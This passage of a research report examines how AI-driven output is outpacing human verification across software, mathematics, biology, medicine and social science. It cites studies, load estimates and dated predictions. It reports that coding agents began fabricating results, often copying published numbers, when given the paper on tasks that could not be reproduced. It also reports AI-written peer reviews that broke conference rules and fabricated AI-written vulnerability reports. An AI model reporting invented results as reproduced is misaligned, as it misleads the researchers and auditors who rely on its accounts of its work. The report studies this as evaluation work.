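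Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The earlier period includes a year when authors could use ChatGPT, so the full increase is probably larger. Gartenberg and colleagues scored each abstract with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and found that AI-assisted manuscripts account for nearly all the growth.

Editors rejected 70% of the most heavily AI-written manuscripts without review, compared with 44% of those with little or no AI text. They invited revisions for 3% of the first group and 12% of the second. This doesn't prove that AI makes papers worse, because the AI score no longer had a significant association with the decision when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author. Pangram also can't detect whether AI ran the analysis, which matters more for whether a finding is true.

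The journal coped by recruiting, going from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. The load on each senior editor stayed level or fell, but some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. These editors are volunteers, and a journal can't keep doubling their number.

The largest AI conferences are growing much faster. Two of them, ICLR and ICML, together received 23,779 papers in 2025 and 44,180 in 2026, an increase of 86% (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*). If that continued, submissions would double about every 13 months. Conferences can ask every author to review, which works if the growth comes from new authors but not if each author writes more papers.

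Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied three preprint servers, including SSRN, where many social scientists post their work. According to Gartenberg and colleagues, authors in that study who adopted AI posted 36% more preprints than those who didn't. The data end in June 2024, so they don't cover the much stronger systems released since.

In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov (2025) searched more than 30,000 possible predictors of stock returns, kept the 96 that passed a strict set of tests, and had language models write three complete papers about each. The three versions gave the same result different names and theoretical explanations, and some of the papers cited works that don't exist. A referee who received one of the 288 papers couldn't tell that the theory came after the result, or that two other papers explained the same numbers differently.

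*Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article on AI in peer review, notes that when reviewers are nearly at capacity, a journal has to accept longer delays or lower its standards. Some reviewers have turned to AI instead. At *Organization Science*, more than 30% of reviews now contain some AI writing. According to a Pangram study that Jayaram and colleagues cite, AI wrote 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews entirely, against the conference's rules.

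AI-written reviews at *Organization Science* focus more on theory and less on data than human-written reviews of the same manuscripts. They have no measurable effect on editors' decisions, perhaps because editors ignore them. A journal that counts such reviews as checks will overestimate how much checking it does.

### AI agents that rerun the analysis

AI can do much more for reproduction. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that write and run programs on their own. The researchers gave them the data and code from 54 papers and asked for specific results, such as one coefficient from a regression table, across 221 tasks.

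| | Tasks correct | Papers with every task correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 93% | 78% |
| Codex | 62% | 36% |

In 2024, the best agent on an older test solved only 19% of the hardest tasks. Much of the gap between the two newer agents, Claude Code and Codex, came from how they handled missing software packages and file paths that worked only on the author's computer. Claude Code repaired such problems every time, while Codex gave no answer on 18% of the tasks.

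These rates apply only to papers whose code works. Alizadeh and colleagues first ran everything by hand and kept only results that came out identical three times. They also included ten tasks with missing data or code, and both agents correctly reported every time that nobody could reproduce those results.

The agents began to invent results when they also received the published paper. Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell to 63%, or 11 wrong answers out of 30 across three runs of ten tasks. Usually the agent had copied the number from the paper. Prompts that asked for results close to the published ones had a similar effect. A journal that uses an agent as an auditor should therefore hide the published results from it, as Kohler and colleagues did after their early agents copied the answers.

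Kohler and colleagues set a harder task, giving agents the data and a description of the methods but no code. All 48 papers had already passed the Institute for Replication's checks. The three best agents got the direction of an effect right 85% to 91% of the time. Most errors came from papers that didn't describe their methods fully, so the test also identified papers that a human reader couldn't have reproduced from the text.

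The scale is also new. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) applied an AI-assisted workflow to 384 political science studies. The Institute for Replication needed 347 researchers to check 110 papers, although those researchers also tried alternative analyses and looked for mistakes.

AI can also try alternative analyses. In the Multi100 project, 507 analysts reanalyzed 100 published studies over several years. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model with these analysts on 82 of the studies. The model reached the original conclusion in 95% of them, compared with 83% for the human analysts. It came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in 40%, compared with 28% for the humans.

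Agreement with the original paper is a poor measure of skill here, so this result is weak evidence that AI outperforms human analysts. An analyst who called every claim "supported" without opening the data would agree with the original every time. The model had also read the papers. Its estimates correlated with the published effects (0.46) but hardly at all with the human analysts' estimates (0.11), which suggests that reading the papers influenced its choices. Holtdirk and colleagues make the same point more cautiously and recommend the method as a screening tool.

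Reproducing a paper's results can miss errors in its code. In an earlier version of the Institute for Replication's study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024), the researchers found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, although they reproduced more than 85% of the results. An AI agent that reruns code containing an error gets the same wrong number and reports a success.

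Replication by agents has barely started. *ReproRepo* (2026), which audits the code of 1,149 conference papers, lists similar projects. Only one of them, ReplicatorBench, asks agents to find new data and test a paper's claim again, and it covers 19 papers.

### Finding errors in the text

AI systems have also quickly become better at spotting errors in manuscripts. The 21% detection rate in *The Verification Bottleneck* matches the best score on SPOT, a 2025 test that uses real papers whose authors later admitted a mistake or retracted the work. Jayaram and colleagues at Google tried newer systems on part of SPOT. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of the errors. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which splits a paper into sections and checks each one several times, found 90%.

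The improvement is real, but these numbers overstate it. Jayaram and colleagues used only 29 errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science, and their grader accepted any description equivalent to the known mistake, while the original test required a closer match. Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which much weaker models found 7 of 13 errors that researchers had planted.

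Nobody has shown a similar rate for social science, where the typical mistake is harder to see on the page. A flawed proof contains everything needed to refute it, but a survey paper may read perfectly even if its authors dropped inconvenient participants or tried 20 outcomes and reported one. Neither an AI nor a human reviewer can detect that from the manuscript alone.

False alarms also take up time. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that raises ten issues each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of catching the critical error. After ten readings, a person has to sort through about 100 issues to find one real error. At ten minutes per issue, that takes almost 17 hours, more than three times the five-hour review assumed above. Their tool removes duplicates and checks claims against a web search, but only 65% of the ICML authors who answered a survey about it, and 56% of those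 at a theory conference, called its comments mostly or entirely factual.

The tool is most useful when authors run it before submitting, because they know the paper and can dismiss a false alarm quickly. More than a third of the ICML respondents said it had found a gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix. Responding was voluntary, so the rate among all authors may well be lower.

### Predicting results without running the study

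A model might also predict what a replication would find. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 US survey experiments and asked it to simulate the participants' answers. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones, and at 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained, so the accuracy can't simply come from memorized results.

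A high correlation means the model put the effects in roughly the right order. It would be just as high if every predicted effect were twice the true size. Survey experiments also suit the method unusually well, because participants read a text and answer questions, which is close to what a language model does. The result is weak evidence that a model can predict whether a job training program raises wages five years later.

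Predictions can help people choose what to check, as can replication markets, in which researchers bet on the outcomes. Suppose a model is right about 70% of the claims that would replicate and 70% of those that wouldn't. Given 1,000 claims with SCORE's 49% success rate, it would predict that about 497 would replicate, and 345 of those, or 69%, would. That list is a much better starting point than the original 1,000, but it still contains 152 claims that wouldn't replicate and leaves out about 148 that would.

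SCORE aimed in part to test how well people and machines predict replication. In a first analysis of its data, Tyner and colleagues found that replication correlated only modestly with other signs of credibility. A model trained on published papers may also favor findings that sound familiar, and so rate surprising true results as doubtful.

### A backlog without a list

Software projects list open bug reports and public registries list clinical trials, but social science has no list of claims awaiting replication. SCORE's 1,500 eligible papers come closest, though researchers compiled them to estimate how often claims hold up, and nobody was waiting for most of the individual results.

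Most unreplicated claims aren't being used. One joins the backlog when someone considers acting on it, such as a school system that might adopt a teaching method because of a single study. The school system usually doesn't ask for a replication, and may not know that nobody has done one, because it assumes that a paper in a good journal has already been checked. A count of requested replications would therefore miss almost all of the backlog.

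Part of the problem goes undetected because many papers lack the data and code needed to check them. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) reports that the great majority of social science papers from before the mid-2000s have no data and code attached, and that most sociology journals still don't require them. The paper suggests a service that would continually try to reproduce published papers. Such a service could produce the first public list of papers that fail reproduction or can't be tested because their files are missing.

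Some claims can't be tested again under the same conditions because they concern one-time events, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the first months of COVID-19. Researchers can study a similar event, but if the result differs, they can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the different setting changed the result. Tyner and colleagues describe a milder case, a 2009 study of American political behavior that used Barack Obama as its example. A replicator today has to choose between Obama, the current president and the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice tests a slightly different claim.

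In other cases, the check is possible but has to wait for new data. Suppose one of the finance papers reports a predictor with 50 years of returns behind it and a t-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) of 3. The t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of years, so even if the effect is real and constant, it would take about 22 years of new returns to reach 2, the usual threshold for significance. Foreign stock markets might allow an earlier test, though not necessarily of the same claim. An AI system can write the paper in minutes, but more computing power would not shorten the wait for new returns.

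## In which field does the backlog form first, and where does it last longest?

The first backlog caused by AI formed in software, some time before May 2026. Social science probably has the longest waits, and had them before AI could write a paper. Software is the only field with a published count of its backlog, so the rest of the comparison relies partly on assumptions.

### One queue for each field

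Every field has several queues, and the tables below use one from each. M marks a figure that someone counted, timed or reported from doing the work. A marks an assumption or a calculation that relies on one.

| Queue | Arrivals | Growth | Screening | One check | Checking capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: flaws found by Anthropic's models, awaiting outside review | 174 a day (M) | Doubling every year (A) | Share removed not published | Hours to days (M) | 20 reviews a day (M) |
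| Mathematics: proofs by AI companies' models | 722 a quarter (A) | Doubling every year (A) | 35% have a formal proof and need only a statement check (M) | 50 hours, or 5 with a formal proof (A) | 200,000 hours a year (A) |
| Materials: crystals that a robotic laboratory tries to make | About 3 a day at the A-Lab (M) | None (A) | Removed 99.9% of GNoME's list in a search for battery materials (M) | A day in the furnace (M), an hour of X-ray reading (A) | One X-ray specialist per laboratory (A) |
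| Biology: hypotheses that a laboratory plans to test | Not counted | Doubling every three years (A) | Removed 99% in Anthropic's enzyme search (M) | Weeks to years (M) | Not counted |
| Medicine: drugs in clinical trials | 117 AI-discovered so far, against about 6,100 in development (M) | AI-discovered drugs double every four years (A) | Share removed not published | About ten years (M) | Trial places 90% full (A) |
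| Social science: published claims that people act on | 5 per 100 papers (A) | 42% in two years at one journal (M) | Up to 15% fail reproduction (M) | Months to years (M) | 1 replication per 100 papers (M) |

These inputs give the following loads and waits for late 2026. The waits exclude the time the check itself takes.

| Field | Load ratio | Confidence | Wait before the check starts | Confidence |
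|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 to 9 (M) | High that it is above 1 | 3 to 4 years (M) | Medium |
| Social science | 5 (A) | Low | 40 years (A) | Very low |
| Biology | About 1 (A) | Low | Months (A) | Low |
| Medicine | 0.9 (A) | Low | Months (A) | Medium |
| Materials | 0.6 (A) | Medium | Days (A) | Medium |
| Mathematics | 0.5 (A) | Low | Weeks, longer in busy specialties (A) | Low |

The lower figure in software's range is the average since May, with reports that skip outside review counted as cleared. The higher figure is the 174 candidates a day since late August divided by the 20 reviews. Anthropic's reports have gone to 680 projects, about seven each, and a volunteer on one project usually can't help with another's reports.

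The mathematics estimate assumes that AI companies together release a batch the size of OpenAI's October one every quarter, and that 2,000 mathematicians each spend 100 hours a year checking the papers. At 50 hours a paper, one batch takes about 25,000 hours to check, so four take half of the hours available. The 50-hour figure is a guess based on page counts, which are a poor guide to how long checking takes. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to check.

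The estimate for social science starts from the finding that about one psychology paper in 100 was a replication. Nobody has counted how many papers people act on. If they act on five in every 100, five claims need a replication for each one that gets it, so the load is 5. If they act on one in 100, the load is 1.

The 90% figure for medicine is also a guess. A quarter of cancer trials can't enroll enough patients, which suggests there is little room for more cancer trials, but other diseases may have more room.

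The biology estimate comes from a survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), *AI in Science*, which asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had changed their work. According to Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments. A backlog grows when the load is above 1, so about two-fifths of these scientists had a load above 1 and the rest had a load at or below it.

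That is weak evidence about biology. The survey covered all fields, and Codreanu's team recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. Scientists may also count ideas they never plan to test as part of their backlog. Codreanu, who works at Google, told Annelies Gamble that the study didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering (Gamble 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

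The survey does help explain how a laboratory falls behind. Scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they spent most of that time on more research. Of those who saved time, 46% used more than a quarter of it to check the AI's output. For a typical user, a quarter would be nearly two hours a week. In the other five hours, scientists produce more ideas to test, while the number of incubators stays the same. Scientists in health and life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on checking, according to Gamble.

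### Four meanings of "first"

The field that falls behind first may not also have the most findings waiting, the longest wait or the most harm from delay. In the table, a rank of 1 means the earliest, largest, longest or most harmful backlog.

| Field | Load passes 1 | Most findings waiting | Longest wait | Most harm while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 (by May 2026) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
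| Biology | 2 (about now) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 3 (late 2027) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Medicine | 4 (2030s) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Materials | 5 (perhaps never) | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Social science | Before AI | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Social science comes first in the second and third rankings only because of the assumptions. If social scientists publish 100,000 papers a year, people act on 5,000 of them, and researchers replicate 1,000, then 40,000 claims are waiting after ten years, which is 40 years of work at that pace. Software has 28,365 candidates that nobody outside Anthropic has looked at, and a wait of three to four years. If only measured queues count, software comes first in all four rankings.

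If the idle stock counted, the second ranking would change completely. Biology would come first with about 200 million unreviewed proteins, followed by medicine with tens of millions of drug-disease pairs and materials science with hundreds of thousands of crystals, with software far behind.

The ranking for harm is the least certain. Attackers use about 1.4% of published flaws, and at that rate they would use about 400 of the 28,365 candidates. They don't yet know about most of these flaws, but anyone with a similar AI model could find them. In medicine, people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis live three to four years on average after diagnosis, so a drug that needs eight years of trials arrives too late for most people who are ill when testing begins. But most of that delay is the trials themselves, and about nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. A shorter queue would save little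 time, so medicine ranks second. If trial time counted as waiting, medicine would rank first.

### Was the obvious guess right?

Software falls behind first because generating findings there takes almost no resources, and social science has the least visible backlog. It is only partly true that mathematics falls behind as early as software for the same reason, and that medicine has the longest wait.

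DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that checking becomes scarce first in mathematics and software, where the whole research loop fits inside a computer. One of his examples shows why many new results don't always cause a backlog. The degree–diameter problem asks for the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps. A public table lists the record for 126 versions of the problem. In 2026, up to 7 October, people replaced records 192 times, in 80 of the 126 cells. A computer can check each new network by counting links and steps, so no reader has to study 192 arguments. DeBardeleben doesn't claim that AI caused the burst of new records, and older record-keeping is incomplete.

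Mathematicians fall behind only on the proofs that still need a human reader. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Thang Luong, who led a Google DeepMind project on AI proofs, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. The load calculation also predicts that reviewers will eventually fall behind. The load is now 0.5, and it would reach 1 in a year if arrivals double every year, or in six months if they double every six months. Specialties that receive twice their share of the papers are already at about 1.

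Findings take longest to check in medicine, but the wait before checking starts is probably longer in some other field. A funded drug typically enters a trial within months, and doctors then need years to follow the patients.

Social science fits the guess best. Its wait may be the longest of all, yet no journal, agency or database records it.

### If checking stays manual

The next table extends the loads to the end of 2029 under three cases, using the growth rates in the first table. In the first case, people keep checking as they do now. In the second, AI checks whatever can be checked by computer, which cuts the human work on each software report by nine-tenths and gives every AI-written proof a formal version. In the third, automated laboratories also triple the capacity for experiments in biology and materials.

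| Field | Late 2026 | Manual | AI checks | AI checks and automated laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 9 | 70 | 7 | 7 |
| Social science | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Biology | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Medicine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1.3 |
| Materials | 0.6 | 0.6 | Below 0.6 | Below 0.6 |

At a load of 70, reviewers would never look at about 99% of the software candidates. Anthropic would surely change its process long before then, so the figure mainly shows that the current one can't last.

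*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) makes a much more extreme forecast, estimating that the gap between scientific output and people's ability to verify it could grow about 250- to 30,000-fold within five years. It assumes that human checking stays constant and the gap doubles every four to seven months. But those doubling times come from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. A system that can complete a task twice as long doesn't necessarily produce twice as many findings, and people won't need to check everything it produces.

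A field can also keep its queue short by checking less carefully. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if a researcher can produce *k* times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewers have no more time, the time per manuscript falls to about 1/*k* of what it was. With 42% more submissions, a five-hour review would shrink to about three and a half hours. The measured load would stay at 1, but reviewers would miss more errors.

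The number of reviewers may also fall. A second paper titled *The Verification Bottleneck*, unrelated to the one on error detection, presents an economic model of peer review in which volunteer reviewers compare the scientific value of an hour of reviewing with that of their other work. They have less reason to agree to review if AI makes their own research more productive or if they expect most submissions to be weak. Capacity would then fall as the load rose, so the load table's assumption of constant capacity may be optimistic.

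### If AI checks what computers can settle

Mathematics gains the most. If every paper came with a formal proof and specialists read only the statements, its load would now be about 0.07 instead of 0.5, and would pass 1 around autumn 2030 instead of late 2027. Mathematics would drop from third to fifth in the load table.

In software, cutting triage work by nine-tenths would raise capacity from 20 to 200 reviews a day, slightly more than the 174 candidates that arrive. The wait for a new candidate would drop from about four years to less than five months. A cut that large is a generous assumption, because a person still has to judge how serious a flaw is. Arrivals would also exceed capacity again within three months because they double every year. Reviewers would confirm about 188 flaws a day while maintainers patched three, so most of the queue would move from verification to repair.

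Social science would rank first, but the margin is too small to mean much. AI agents may soon clear the reproduction backlog, but they can't collect new data, so the amount of replication work stays the same.

AI also helps with some checks that aren't fully formal. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) reports a case in which a Google model, told to criticize its own reasoning, found a subtle flaw in an advanced cryptography proof, and argues that journals will need such tools to triage submissions. One case doesn't show how often such a model would miss a flaw, which journals need to know before relying on it.

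### If automated laboratories multiply

Biology would then improve most. Robots can run binding tests and cell assays overnight, and tripling their capacity would bring the load below 1. Governments have started paying for this. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of automated facilities, according to Google DeepMind.

Tripling is a guess and may be too high for most of biology. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are still fairly limited, "mostly some chemistry experiments", and that work with animals is much harder. Google DeepMind, which is itself investing in automated laboratories, says they suit only some fields and that cells still need time to grow.

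Medicine would move from fourth to third in the load table because more drug candidates would survive laboratory tests and need patients for trials. The estimate depends heavily on how fast AI-discovered drugs enter trials. If their number doubles every four years, there will be a little over 200 by the end of 2029. If it doubles every 18 months, there will be about 600, which would fill nearly all the spare trial places. If it doubles every nine months, as in one tracker, there will be about 3,000, equal to half of all drugs in development today. The fastest estimate is hard to believe, because Isomorphic Labs, a Google DeepMind spin-out and one of the best-known companies in the field, had 17 molecules under development this autumn, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*.

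Automated laboratories hardly help with most of social science. Researchers can already run survey experiments online within days, but replicating a job training program takes as long as the program itself plus the years needed to see whether wages rise.

### More findings without more progress

Even a field that verified everything might not progress faster. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI companies' efforts to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth causes the delay. They call the underlying pattern the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they consider, stayed constant or slowed.

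Narayanan and Kapoor cite several measures of scientific progress. One study found that the number of disruptive papers, which change what later researchers cite, has stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers has grown. Scientists asked to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite huge increases in funding. In 1970, 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only half were. These measures are all proxies, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nobody has a clear definition of progress. AlphaFold, for example, doesn't qualify as disruptive under the first measure.

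They think overproduction may be part of the cause. A scientist can read only so many papers a year. When there are too many, readers stick to famous ones, and unfamiliar ideas are less likely to attract enough people to develop them. Universities make this worse by rewarding the number of papers, which encourages safe projects. Codreanu's survey offers some support for this. About half of respondents said AI had encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also said it had broadened research in their field.

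This bottleneck is separate from the load ratio, which counts only the work of checking whether a claim is right. OpenAI could formalize all 722 of its results, bringing the verification backlog close to zero, and mathematicians might still ignore most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the mathematician William Thurston, who proved so many theorems in one area that graduate students stopped entering it. The theorems were correct, but few people learned the ideas behind them, and Thurston thought neighboring areas suffered.

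The number of scientists who have published a paper has grown even faster than the number of papers, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. So for most of the last century, the number of people who could check papers grew along with the number of papers, and the load ratio had no obvious reason to rise. AI breaks this link by adding research labor without adding people who can judge the results. By mid-August 2026, DeBardeleben notes, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, with the agents writing code and running experiments.

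A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about the AI of July 2025, while AI leaders are predicting the effects of much stronger systems. That weakens the parts of their argument that rely on AI making mistakes, since newer models have solved open problems. But their argument about attention doesn't depend on AI making mistakes, because a better system would write more correct papers, which would compete for the same readers.

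In biology and medicine, adding AI researchers without adding laboratories or patients would mostly increase the backlog. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* is more optimistic, arguing that AI removes the shortage of researchers that has always limited science. Companies can build more AI researchers by building more data centers, and each one can work on a different question. This argument is persuasive for problems that a computer can settle, such as the degree–diameter problem.

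### How one backlog feeds another

A finding that one field hasn't checked can become a tool in another, most often through code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that 43% of the more than 6,000 researchers surveyed at two large German research organizations in 2024 used AI to write code. Interviews with 14 scientists who did so suggest they mostly check the code informally, by running it and looking at the output, reading it line by line, or asking the AI to explain it. None of these checks reliably catches code that runs without errors but gives a plausible wrong number.

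Peer reviewers rarely catch errors in data analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2016 study in which one in five genetics papers contained spreadsheet errors, for example because Excel had changed the gene name Septin 2 to the date 2 September. They also report that machine-learning mistakes affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields even before chatbots became common.

A mathematical error could spread much further. Suppose an AI system invents a faster way to compare protein sequences, with a proof that it gives the wrong match at most once in 10,000 times. The proof has a sign error, and the true rate is one in 100. No mathematician has read the proof, because the paper is one of hundreds. The program runs without crashing, so the curators of a protein database use it to label all its 203 million unreviewed entries. The database now has about two million wrong labels instead of about 20,000.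 A company then picks a drug target partly because of a wrong label, and may learn of the mistake only when the drug fails in patients.

A mathematician could have found the error in perhaps 50 hours. The biologists had no reason to look for it, because their screening tests whether a label fits the program's output, and the label did fit. If a conclusion relies on three unchecked results that are each 90% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. DeBardeleben worries instead about errors that aren't independent, where every project in a program looks plausible but they all fail together because they share one mistaken assumption.

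Faster checking in one field can also create a queue in the next. In the third case, automated laboratories would end biology's backlog but send more successful compounds to hospitals, where testing each one would take far more time and money.

### Predictions for 2027 to 2029

The percentages below are rough judgments. Each prediction would fail if the stated evidence appeared.

1. **Software, end of 2027 (70%).** Anthropic will still have more than 28,365 candidates that it has neither sent to outside reviewers nor reported directly to maintainers. A dashboard showing fewer would refute this. If the number fell because reviewers became faster, the case in which AI does the checking would look more likely. If Anthropic deleted old candidates or stopped publishing, the prediction would be unresolved.

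2. **Mathematics, end of 2028 (70%).** At least 80% of the main results in OpenAI's October 2026 collection will have a formal proof, up from the 35% in the first table. A count like Kevin Buzzard's, which checks whether the Lean code proves the paper's main theorem, would refute this if it found less than 80%. That would also make the late-2027 crossing date more believable.

3. **Biology, by the end of 2028 (65%).** If Codreanu's team repeats its survey, more than 41% of scientists in health and life sciences will say their backlog of untested hypotheses has grown. A lower share, in a survey that recruits people the same way, would refute it.

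4. **Medicine, July 2028 (90%).** Insilico won't have published the 52-week results of rentosertib's phase III trial. The trial enrolled its first patient in September 2026 and needs 320, so earlier results would mean that it enrolled everyone within ten months or stopped early. Either would show that trials can go faster than this forecast assumes.

5. **Medicine, end of 2029 (85%).** Fewer than 1,000 AI-discovered drugs will have entered clinical trials, counted the same way as the 117 in the 2026 survey. A higher count would refute this and suggest that trial places will fill up much sooner.

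6. **Materials, end of 2029 (85%).** Chemists will have made fewer than 1% of the 381,000 crystals that GNoME predicted in 2023, or 3,810. A search of the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database that found more would refute this. It would also mean that laboratories want far more of these crystals than the forecast assumes.

7. **Social science, end of 2028 (70%).** At least one leading journal in economics, political science or psychology will run an AI reproduction check on every accepted paper whose data and code are available. If none does, the prediction fails.

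8. **Social science, end of 2029 (85%).** Replications will still make up less than 2% of psychology papers. A new count in the style of Makel, Plucker and Hegarty's that found 2% or more would refute this, and the estimated load of 5 would then be too high.

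## What happens when findings are used before they are checked?

People can act on an unchecked finding that turns out to be false, or ignore one that turns out to be true. Both mistakes do more harm the longer the finding goes unchecked.

### How each loss grows with the wait

Suppose an AI system suggests 100 changes to the machines in a factory, and engineers need a test run to tell whether a change works. Half of the changes would work. A good change saves $10,000 a month. A bad one costs $5,000 a month in spoiled goods, plus $20,000 to undo. If the engineers adopt all 100 untested, the 50 bad ones cost $250,000 a month until the tests are done, and then $1 million to undo. If they adopt none, they miss $500,000 a month in savings.

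| Wait for the tests | Loss from adopting all 100 | Loss from adopting none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1.25 million | $0.5 million |
| 4 months | $2 million | $2 million |
| 12 months | $4 million | $6 million |
| 36 months | $10 million | $18 million |

If the tests will take less than four months, the engineers should wait for them, and otherwise they should adopt the changes now. If only 20 of the 100 changes work, adopting them all costs $400,000 a month plus $1.6 million to undo the bad ones, while adopting none costs $200,000 a month, so waiting is better however long the tests take. Ignoring the cost of undoing changes, adopting before testing is better than waiting when the share of findings that are true is above H/(H + B), which is one-third in this example. H is the monthly harm from a false finding, and B is the monthly benefit from a true one.

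Real losses rarely grow this evenly. A false finding does more damage once people build on it, as when databases copy a wrong protein label. Delay can also make a true finding lose its value, if an attacker finds the security flaw first or the patient dies. The engineers need a true-positive rate for their calculation, and they can get one only by testing some of the changes.

### Invented flaws in the official list

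In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 reports of security flaws, many of them in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, an analysis for the security company JFrog, Berger (2026) concluded that 54 of the reports were made up and one described a real bug. Some of the 55 had already reached the CVE list and the US National Vulnerability Database. The six SQLite entries that Berger examined closely had severity scores from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10, and Red Hat, a large Linux vendor, briefly gave one of them a 10.

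Berger compared each report with SQLite's code and ran the attack supplied with it. One report cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. Another attributed the alleged flaw to a function that SQLite's developers added years after the version it listed. None of the six attacks crashed SQLite. The evidence that AI wrote the reports is weaker, since it rests mostly on their fabricated details and on GPTZero, a program meant to detect AI text.

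These findings got through even though anyone could have looked up the line numbers in a minute. Berger explains that no step in the process requires anyone to reproduce a bug. Since February 2024, analysts at the national database have not examined every entry. Richard Hipp, who created SQLite, complains in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE list, accepts entries from anyone without validation but requires validation to remove one. MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers.

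The fake entries lasted only a few days. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, wrote that MITRE seemed to have rejected them all on the day JFrog published its analysis. The rejection was quick because SQLite is famous and several companies had looked into the reports. False reports about a little-used program might not get that scrutiny. The 54 entries would be about 0.05% of the year's list, so the episode shows how easily a false entry gets in but is little evidence of how many others have.

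Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, thinks the AI agents that companies trust to repair bugs are the most likely to be fooled. An agent that receives a report about a function that doesn't exist might write a patch for it and damage working code. Berger raises the same risk, but neither gives an example of it happening.

### A study that spread before anyone saw its data

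In November 2024, an MIT economics PhD student posted a preprint about an AI tool in a company with more than 1,000 researchers. It claimed that teams using the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and generated 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* (2025). The student had submitted the paper to a leading journal. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that The Economist and The Wall Street Journal covered it and that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it.

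Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists thanked in the paper, took their concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. MIT publicly disowned the work on 16 May. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, Acemoglu and Autor say they have "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

Readers could cite the study for six months without a warning, though MIT was already investigating it for the last three. MIT hasn't explained what went wrong, citing student privacy law, so outsiders still can't say which numbers were false. As far as anyone has reported, a person, not an AI system, produced the study. Its history is still relevant because it offered precise figures on a question with almost no other data, and readers of an AI-written study that did the same would be in the same position. Peer review might not have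 helped much, since referees seldom ask a company to confirm that the data exist. Stanford's page lists who mentioned the study, but not whether any of them made a decision because of it.

### Do findings lose influence when they fail?

A finding can stay in use after it fails a check, which adds to the harm of using it early. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy's *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021) compares citations to 80 papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The gap was just as large after the replication results came out, and only 12% of the later citations to the failed papers mentioned the failure.

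Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. Specialists who bet on the replications were fairly good at predicting which would fail, so they had doubts before the replications were done. But the study couldn't test this explanation, and its sample of 80 papers is small, given that a few famous ones get most of the citations.

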